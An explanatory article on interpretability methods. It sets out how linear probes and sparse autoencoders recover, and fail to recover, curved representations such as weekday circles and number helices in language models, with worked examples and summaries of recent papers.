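# Linear probes and sparse feature dictionaries: what each shows and misses about the geometry of a model's representations

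## What linear probes and sparse dictionaries are

Linear probes and sparse dictionaries are interpretability methods that researchers use to study what a trained neural network represents in the numbers inside it. A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to those numbers to predict something they chose beforehand, such as the year that a text mentions. A sparse dictionary is a long list of patterns that an algorithm extracts from the numbers without any such choice, and people work out afterwards what the patterns mean. Both methods use straight lines to describe what a network represents, but dates, numbers and several other quantities lie on curves inside language models, and this mismatch strongly affects what either method can find.

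### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's activation. Just as latitude and longitude fix a place on a map, the thousands of numbers in a large model's activation fix a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

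Most current language models are transformers, in which all the layers share one running activation per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the numbers the model looks up for that token at the start) and the output of every layer so far. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back in. A layer can undo an earlier addition only by adding its negative. The stream has no preferred coordinates, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the space and pay little attention to its individual axes.

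### Directions and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model represents each concept as a direction and combines concepts by adding them. A person who walks three blocks north and two blocks east arrives at one particular corner, and the position of that corner gives both distances back. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the idea as a formula:

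activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Each W is the fixed direction for one concept, and each x is how strongly that concept is present. Researchers expected networks to tend to use this format because most of a network's computation is linear.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a model stores more than d concepts by using directions that overlap a little. This works as long as few of the concepts are active at once. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, which is called interference. In the smallest experiment in *Toy Models*, a network had to represent five made-up features in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was usually absent, it represented more of them, and at high enough sparsity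 it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. These were tiny networks on synthetic data, and the paper left open how much carries over to real ones.

Superposition also makes concepts harder to read out than to put in. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) pointed out that concepts can enter the activation linearly without a linear map being able to recover them, though people often conflate the two claims. For a million concepts with a hundred active at a time, they calculated that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active ones, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical transformer has 4,096, which is between the two. Both figures come from growth formulas with the unknown constants set to one, so the gap between them is more informative than either number.

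### Linear probes

A linear probe computes

prediction = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction, and w·x measures how far along it the activation lies.

To predict a quantity such as a year, researchers use ordinary linear regression. They collect activations for which they know the quantity's true value and choose the w and b that minimize the sum of squared errors. For a yes-or-no concept, they pass the same sum through a logistic function, which turns it into a probability. With several classes, each class gets its own weights, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In all three cases, the fair measure of a probe is its performance on activations that the researchers held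 back from the fitting.

Alain and Bengio introduced the method for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They trained the probes separately from the model so that the measurement could not change it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of validation images. The error fell at almost every successive block, reaching 31% at the last. Since a layer cannot add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, the falling error means that the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use.

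In the same paper, the random layers of a small, untrained digit-recognising network reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence that a model learned the concept, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Looking at single neurons instead of using probes is difficult because neurons tend to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition is the cause, the remedy is to look for the overlapping directions themselves. A sparse dictionary is a large set of learned directions of which only a few are needed to rebuild any one activation. Researchers usually learn one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves.

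The encoder decides how strongly each feature is active:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

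The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many features active, and λ sets its weight. Designers usually fix each dᵢ at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths, without making fewer features active. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each activation. Some such restriction is essential because, with more features than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of features rebuild the same activation, and sparsity is used to choose among them.

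Each row of the encoder has the same form as a probe, followed by a ReLU, but its weights are learned by reconstructing the activation rather than by predicting labels.

Sparse coding dates from the 1990s. In the autumn of 2023, two groups drew wide attention to its use on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used 8 billion activations from a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and closely studied one with 4,096 features.

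Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s". Other features in the dictionary handled the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE in which one shared set of features rebuilds the activations of several layers or models at once.

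### Days of the week on a circle

It is not obvious how the basic form of either tool would represent a concept like the day of the week. The days repeat in a cycle, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Seven points on a circle can keep this spacing for the whole week, which is impossible on a line.

In this literature, a manifold is a low-dimensional curve or surface on which the activations for a concept's values lie. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle's is one, because the angle is enough. Its ambient subspace is the smallest flat space that contains it, which for a circle is a plane. A circle of weekdays therefore takes up two of the model's thousands of dimensions but represents only one quantity. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the term "manifold"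 is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported the finding that made such shapes hard to ignore. The paper first distinguishes a truly two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features side by side. It calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into either two statistically independent parts or parts that are never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would split in the first way, and one for breed of dog in the second. A circle splits in neither way, since each of its two coordinates constrains the other.

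The researchers then searched for such features with SAEs. Two decoder directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for most points on it, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The dictionary is more likely to learn many directions in the plane, each covering a different part of the circle. So the researchers grouped similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Days and months also did so in Mistral 7B. On an automatic score for irreducibility, the GPT-2 groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The researchers could not explain why they could interpret so few of the other high-scoring groups.

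A picture of a circle does not show that the model uses it, so Engels and colleagues gave models calendar problems, such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. They then moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 got 8 of the 49 weekday problems right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

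The result challenges less of the linear representation hypothesis than the paper's title might suggest. In a reply in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separated the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features combine by addition and vary in intensity by scaling. Olah thought the second much more important, and a circle is compatible with it. If one fixes a point on the circle, such as Tuesday, and varies only its intensity, the activations lie along a straight ray. A single direction can therefore represent whether the day is Tuesday, though not which day it is. Engels and colleagues agree on this point and dispute only the first claim.

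Engels and colleagues saw "very early on Monday" shift towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, and took this as evidence that the weekday circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the circle, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore does represent the time of day, but off the circle. The seven days do sit in a circle, but the arcs between them do not seem to be part of the model's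 representation. Weekdays take only seven values, however, and Gupta and colleagues left open whether a truly continuous concept such as colour behaves differently.

### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues put directions and curves into one model, the "additive mixture of manifolds". It keeps the sum from the linear representation hypothesis and changes what goes into it:

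activation = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ

Each p is a point on a different manifold, and the number of terms, s, is far smaller than the number of manifolds available to the network. If a French text mentions Tuesday, one term might be Tuesday's point on the weekday circle, and another might be a step along a direction for French. If Monday is at angle zero and e₁ and e₂ are the two axes of the circle's plane, Tuesday's point is r(cos(360°/7) e₁ + sin(360°/7) e₂), or about r(0.62 e₁ + 0.78 e₂), where r is the radius.

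The formula from *Toy Models* is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, so each point on a manifold is a strength times a fixed direction. In the general model, superposition occurs when the dimensions of all the ambient subspaces add up to more than the dimension of the activation. Bhalla and colleagues adopt this model because it makes precise what a tool would have to recover, namely which manifolds are present and where on each one the activation sits. They do not assert that real networks obey it.

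A linear probe with a single weight vector w has only one direction, so it projects a circle onto a line. A sparse dictionary has many directions, but each is straight, so it tends to split the circle among several features. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the AI company Goodfire, compares a dictionary's features to the blind men in the proverb, who each touch one part of an elephant and draw a conclusion about the whole.

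A probe also requires someone to choose what to look for and supply labels, whereas an SAE needs only activations. Alain and Bengio described a probe as a way to ask whether a chosen factor is present in a given part of the model. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, likewise describes probes as predicting characteristics that researchers define beforehand, such as the number of lines in a program. SAE features are described only after training, and the descriptions are not always accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe features and tested how well each description predicted the feature's activity on other text, the first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect. Engels and colleagues needed both tools. They found the weekday circle with a dictionary, without supplying a list of days, but to move an activation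 from one day to another they fitted a probe with the days as labels.

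## What a linear probe's score says about a curved representation

A linear probe with one output measures only how far the activation lies along its weight vector w, so changing the part of the activation at right angles to w doesn't change the prediction. If a model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, the probe uses one direction and ignores the 4,095 at right angles to it.

Researchers usually score a regression probe with R²:

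R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the true values and their mean)

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the mean. When the values of a concept lie in order along a straight line, the probe can point along that line without losing information. When they lie on a curve, R² can be low even though the activations determine the value exactly. It can also be close to 1 even though much of the detail lies in the dimensions the probe discards.

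### Seven days on a circle

Suppose that a model places the days of the week at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, with no noise. Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, and day k has the coordinates x₁ = cos(360°k/7) and x₂ = sin(360°k/7). These two numbers identify the day with certainty. Linear regression of the day number on them gives

predicted day = 3 − x₁ − 2.08x₂

| Day | True number | Predicted number |
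|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2.00 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1.20 |
| Thursday | 3 | 3.00 |
| Friday | 4 | 4.80 |
| Saturday | 5 | 5.25 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4.00 |

The squared errors add up to 9.4 and the squared differences from the mean to 28, so R² is 1 − 9.4/28, or about 0.66. After rounding, only the predictions for Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday are correct. Monday gets Wednesday's number, and Sunday gets Friday's. These two days have the largest errors because they are neighbours on the circle but are numbered 0 and 6. Starting the week on a different day would move the errors to other days and leave R² unchanged.

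No other choice of w solves the problem. If w points at Monday, Tuesday and Sunday get the same value because they lie at equal distances on either side of it. The same happens with Wednesday and Saturday, and with Thursday and Friday. Turning w a little separates these pairs, but whichever way it points, at least two days get values within 0.19 of each other, while neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart.

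Researchers can instead train a probe with two outputs, one to predict the cosine of the day's angle and the other to predict the sine. Both fit perfectly, and together they give the angle and therefore the day. The R² of 0.66 means only that the day number is not a linear function of the activation, which still encodes the day.

The linear probe's predictions rise and fall in a wave around the circle. In *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues (2026) studied the general effect, in which a linear function takes on the bend of the surface where it is evaluated. They fitted probes for properties such as brightness to the activations of five image models on 86,471 galaxies. The inherited bend improved the fit in 79% to 99% of the neighbourhoods they examined. Where it didn't match the property's own curve, it added local errors, which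 a single overall R² averages away. Correcting for the bend raised R² within neighbourhoods by less than 0.01, and less than half of that gain came from curvature. The loss on these galaxies was therefore tiny compared with the loss on a closed circle. In language models, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found curvature that limits how far a single global direction is valid.

### A hundred numbers on a helix

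The opposite error is easier to miss. Suppose that a model represents each number t from 0 to 99 at the point

(t/10, cos(360°t/10), sin(360°t/10))

with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. The points form a helix that makes one turn every ten numbers, so the position around the turn represents the last digit.

Linear regression of t on the three coordinates gives a w that points almost exactly along the first coordinate, and the prediction is roughly ten times that coordinate. The noise of 0.1 therefore becomes a typical error of 1 in the predicted number. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833, so R² is roughly 1 − 1/833, or 0.999.

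Along the probe, however, neighbouring numbers are only 0.1 apart, which is no more than the noise. In the full space they are about 0.63 apart, because each step also moves the point around the turn. Separating 41 from 42 with a cut halfway between them gives the wrong answer about 31% of the time along the probe, but only about 0.1% of the time in the full space. Rounding the probe's output gives the right number only 38% of the time, despite the R² of 0.999.

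The probe also misrepresents which numbers are close together. In the full space, 41 is closer to 51 (distance 1.0) than to 43 (distance 1.19). On the probe's line, 51 is five times as far from 41 as 43 is.

R² is so high because it compares the errors with the spread of all hundred numbers. The same probe's R² would drop to about 0.88 if it were scored only on the numbers from 40 to 49. An R² for a quantity with a wide range therefore needs a second figure, such as the typical error in the quantity's own units.

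Shapes of this kind occur in real models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that character counts lie on a helix-like curve. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied arithmetic in GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, where earlier researchers had reported that numbers lie on a helix. In all 338 of their best-supported comparisons, the winning shape was either a helix whose radius changes with the value or a torus, which combines two circles.

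### Flat and curved surfaces with the same score

The helix has a straight axis that a probe can find. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, showed that a representation can also have a near-perfect linear readout because the network computes many random nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity.

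Their simulation passed pairs of numbers that filled a flat square through a trained network and an untrained one. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from each. The activations lay on a flat plane in the network trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, but on a saddle in the untrained network. The saddle bent in directions the probe did not use.

To tell the two apart, Kutluozen and colleagues ran the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the numbers. This reverse R² was about 0.99 for the trained network and 0.2 for the untrained one. They then applied both tests to DINOv3, a pretrained image model, using drawn scenes containing six people and animals whose positions they knew. The ordinary R² was 0.88 and the reverse R² was 0.18, so a linear probe could predict the positions well, but the positions linearly accounted for less than a fifth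 of the variation in the activations.

A low reverse R² is hard to interpret by itself. Activations also vary with everything else in the scene, which twelve position coordinates could not fully explain under any arrangement. A faithful curve also scores low, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. On the noise-free circle of weekdays, the reverse R² for the day number is 0.33, even though the activation encodes only the day.

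### Probes that learn the task

A linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights, which it can use to memorise. It can assign any seven numbers to the average activations for the seven days of the week, unless those seven points fit into fewer than six dimensions. A perfect R² for the day number could therefore come from seven unrelated directions, with no line or circle involved. Testing on held-out activations does not rule this out, because they cover the same seven days.

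In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured a probe's ability to memorise. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it every time the word occurred. The model could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

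| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. But the large neural network learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a token is.

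For a quantity such as the day of the week, the equivalent control is to shuffle which number is assigned to each day. If a probe predicts the shuffled numbers just as well, its score shows that the activations distinguish the days but doesn't support any particular order. Another safeguard is to leave every example of some values out of the training data. If a probe trained without any numbers in the forties still places them correctly between the thirties and the fifties, it cannot have memorised them.

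Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that they look nothing like language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that was the least selective of those compared, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the activations also represent word identity.

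Researchers still use the method, with controls for the shortcuts a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, with an average AUC difference of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

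### Correlated concepts and unstable directions

A probe that relies on a property correlated with the target will also have high selectivity, meaning it does well on the real labels and badly on random ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore makes too strong an inference when it takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation genuinely encodes the target property.

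*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a minimal example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review is positive about the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for the food. Compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

With α at 0.5, the second score is 0 or 0.5 for bad service and 1 or 1.5 for good service. A cut at 0.75 classifies every review correctly, just as it does for the first score. The two scores therefore have the same accuracy, although the second also depends on the food. To find the difference, one has to keep the service fixed and vary the food.

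*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B for how it resolves conflicts between instructions. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, about 47 points above the roughly 0.50 it reached with shuffled labels. But a classifier that used only surface features of the prompts, and no activations, reached about 0.80, so the activations added only about 17 points.

In arithmetic, one concept can completely determine a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit can succeed by reading the partial product. Kumar and colleagues could decode 89% of the combinations of model, task, layer and concept they tested, using a criterion that required only that the averages for different values vary more than expected by chance. Where a concept had known relatives, they removed the relatives' directions from the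 activations and fitted the shape again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape did not increase, and they classed the shape as inherited from a related concept. This strict rule also counts a shape as inherited when the model builds the concept by adding its relatives together. Still, even a clear circle in a probe's output may belong to something other than the labeled concept.

The probe's direction can also be poorly determined. If the activations in a dataset do not vary along some direction v, adding any multiple of v to w changes no prediction on that dataset, apart from a constant shift that b can cancel. With 300 activations in 4,096 dimensions, there are almost 3,800 independent directions like this. The fitting procedure has to choose among weight vectors that give the same predictions by some other rule, such as preferring small weights.

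In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured how much directions change from sample to sample. They split pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in half and computed a sentiment direction from each half by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's. They then compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For English, the similarity was between 0.74 and 0.87. For Yoruba in one small Gemma model, it was only 0.10, yet a probe at the same layer classified 62.5% of messages correctly, which is modest but above chance. The weights of logistic probes agreed even less between halves than these directions did, in all 23 combinations they could compare.

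A probe's w is thus one direction that works for prediction, and there may be many others. It need not be the direction that most affects the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that these directions differ for truthfulness and sentiment in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Under superposition, w can even be almost at right angles to the direction that represents the concept, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

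### Nonlinear probes

On the noise-free circle, a nonlinear probe can account for the curve that a linear probe misses. It can compute the angle from the two coordinates, which raises R² from 0.66 to 1.

A flexible probe has more to estimate than a linear one. Part of a probe's expected error, called bias, comes from being unable to fit the true relationship. Another part, called variance, comes from fitting the accidents of a particular sample. In ordinary linear regression, the variance part is roughly σ²p/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, p the number of weights and n the number of examples. A probe with ten times as many weights therefore needs about ten times as many examples to keep the variance the same. A general quadratic probe on 4,096 dimensions would have about 8.4 million weights, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. Kernel methods and neural networks restrict the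 functions a probe can fit in various ways, but they still allow a much larger set than a linear probe does.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, compared nonlinear probes for social bias with linear ones. The probes used activations from six language models to identify which of two demographic groups, such as men or women, a text mentioned. Across 72 settings, most with 300 examples, a kernel classifier, which judges new activations by their similarity to the training examples, had a median AUC 0.068 below the linear probe's. A small neural network's was 0.015 below. The kernel classifier never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005, and the neural network did so in 4 settings. The linear probe detected the group in 69 settings, the neural network in 53 and the kernel classifier in 46. Hai and Li concluded that at this sample size, nonlinear probes lose more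 from added variance than they gain from the extra structure they capture.

On these tasks, however, the nonlinear probes had little room to improve on the linear one. When every text mentioned a group, the linear probe had an AUC of 1.000. When only 30% did, it scored between 0.67 and 0.73, and Hai and Li calculated that no probe could exceed about 0.755, because the remaining texts had random labels. With so little bias to remove, the extra flexibility could add little except variance. For day numbers on a circle, a linear probe has a mean squared error of 1.34 however much data it gets, so a nonlinear probe has far more room to improve on it.

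Hai and Li also tested curvature directly, with two artificial classes on a sphere. A linear probe can use only the straight-line distance between the classes, which is shorter than the distance along the surface. The nonlinear probes recovered none of the difference. Even a method given the true sphere, which measured distances along it, had an AUC of 0.934, against 0.933 for the linear probe, because noise in every direction had blurred the positions on the sphere. However, separating two classes needs only one boundary, so this result does not show how nonlinear probes would do on a quantity that runs around a full circle.

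With more data, the results are mixed. In *POOLBENCH*, Agarwal (2026) trained probes for 17 concepts on 1,400 texts each. For six of the concepts, including toxicity and the sentiment of film reviews, a neural network beat the linear probe by at least 0.03 AUC in Llama and Gemma. On five difficult concepts, such as causation and contrast, the neural network overfitted and scored 0.008 to 0.18 lower. The paper lists two concepts in both groups, so the exact counts are doubtful, but the results show that nonlinear probes sometimes find information that linear ones miss.

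A better score would still not identify the shape of a representation. Suppose one model places the seven days on a circle, another places them in order along a line from Monday to Sunday, and a third scatters them at random. A sufficiently flexible probe can reach an R² of 1 on all three, even though the distances between the days differ. Sunday and Monday are one step apart on the circle, six steps apart on the line, and could be any distance apart among the scattered points.

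## Probing for shape with several directions

To distinguish a circle from a line, a method has to keep several directions and preserve the distances between values along them. Researchers can do this with labels and linear tools in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the shape they must specify beforehand. For example, averaging activations requires no guess about the shape, while fitting a helix requires its formula.

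### Averages for each value

To study the weekdays, a researcher runs the model on many sentences that mention each day, records the activation at one layer and one token position, and averages the activations for each day. The researcher then applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the seven averages. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The researcher plots the points along the first two or three of these directions and joins them in calendar order to see the shape.

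Averaging helps because it cancels out whatever else the sentences are about. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes an activation as

activation = φ(z) + η

where φ(z) is the point on the manifold for the value z, and η is the contribution of everything else in the text. If η is independent of z, its average is the same for every value, and the averages trace out the manifold with a constant shift. Real text can easily break this assumption. Sentences about 1943 mention war more often than sentences about 1963, so the averages for those years would differ partly because of the war.

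The researcher has to choose the sentences, the layer, the token, the number of components to plot and, for a continuous quantity, the width of the bins. On the helix of a hundred numbers described earlier, each bin ten numbers wide would average over one complete turn, so the plot would no longer show the turns.

PCA also ranks directions by variance, which need not match their importance. On the same helix, the straight axis has a variance of about 8.3, and each of the two circular coordinates has 0.5. A plot of the first two components would therefore show a wave, and only a plot of the second against the third would show the circle. With few values, PCA can also suggest structure that isn't there. The averages for the seven days span at most six dimensions, so the first two components always hold at least a third of the variance, even if the days are in no order.

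### One classifier per value

Instead of averaging, researchers can train a softmax classifier with a separate weight vector for each value or range of values, then run PCA on those vectors. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* used 150 such classifiers for character counts.

The weights can form a different shape from the averages because they show which directions best separate one value from the others, not where the activations lie. Suppose the activations for every value v scatter around their average μᵥ with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the noise varies in each direction. The best weights for v are then Σ⁻¹μᵥ. If the averages for the days lie on a perfect circle but the noise has four times as much variance along one axis of the circle's plane as along the other, the weights scale down the noisier axis by a factor of four relative to the other. PCA on the weights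 would then show an ellipse four times as long as it is wide.

The experimenter chooses the ranges of values and the penalty on large weights. The penalty and the training procedure both affect the weights, so a shape that appears under only one setting may come from the fitting rather than from the model's representations. A classifier can also recognise every value with high accuracy while its weight vectors are all about equally far apart, in which case the weights give no evidence of an order.

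### A helix fitted to numbers

Researchers who already suspect a particular shape can fit it directly. The probe with a sine and a cosine output, described earlier, predicts the coordinates of a circle from the activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the regression in the other direction and predicted the activation from the number a:

activation ≈ C·B(a)

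B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

C is a matrix of coefficients, and the four periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The result is a generalised helix in which four circles share one straight axis. It has nine terms, although the sine term with period 2 is zero for every whole number.

To choose the periods, they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the activations repeat at each period. The transform showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They added 100 because that component was also strong and because people count in base ten. They then reduced the activations at each layer to 100 principal components, found C by linear regression, and mapped the result back to the full space.

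This kind of regression always returns the best-fitting helix, even if the activations do not form one. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested whether the model could calculate with the fitted points. They gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong number in it, replaced the activation on that number with the helix's point for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. For comparison, they patched in the whole original activation, its first nine principal components, and a nine-term polynomial in a. The table gives the increase at the best layer.

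| Task | Whole activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovered most of the effect of the whole activation and more than twice as much as the polynomial did. In three of the other tasks it did worse than PCA, and for division by 5 it was no better than the polynomial. The activations therefore contain information about numbers that the helix omits.

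The fit also depends on seemingly minor choices about which numbers to include. The peak at period 2 disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. Along the first principal component, the representations jump at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently and that a helix fitted to numbers below 100 should not be extended to larger ones.

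### Curves learned from the data

Modell's Manifold Probe does not need a formula. An ordinary linear probe predicts z itself, but the Manifold Probe looks for a function f of z that a linear probe can predict well. It chooses f, w and b together to minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The two penalties discourage large weights and wiggly functions. The function must also have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because otherwise f = 0 would give a perfect fit. After finding one function, the method looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression finds the direction uₖ that goes with each function fₖ, which gives the curve

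φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

On the weekday circle, f₁ and f₂ would be a sine and a cosine.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7B with the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, using half of them for testing. Some of the learned functions of the date were easier to predict from the activations than the date itself. After a rotation that made each function close to zero over most of the range, the first five functions roughly separated the decades. For the locations of 17,381 places in the United States, many of the rotated functions each picked out a single state.

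The researcher still has to choose a family of functions, here smooth curves made of many short cubic pieces, and a way to set the penalties. If a function doesn't reflect anything in the activations, its R² on the test half is zero or below, and Modell stopped adding functions when the scores stayed below zero.

### Distances instead of values

Another approach is to specify how far apart the values should be and to look for a projection with those distances. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, look for the matrix W that minimises

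Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of examples, where d is the distance between the labels yᵢ and yⱼ under the hypothesised shape. Suppose that the labels are dates, scaled so that 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1. For a line, d is the difference between the two labels, so these two dates are as far apart as any can be. For a circle, d is the straight-line distance between two points on its edge, which puts them next to each other. For unordered clusters, d is 0 for equal labels and 1 for all others.

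Tiblias and colleagues compared seven such distance functions on small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that answered questions about dates, times and durations. They scored each shape by its stress on held-out examples. Stress is the sum of squared differences between the projected and ideal distances, divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances. Calendar dates appeared as a circle, and other quantities as lines or clusters.

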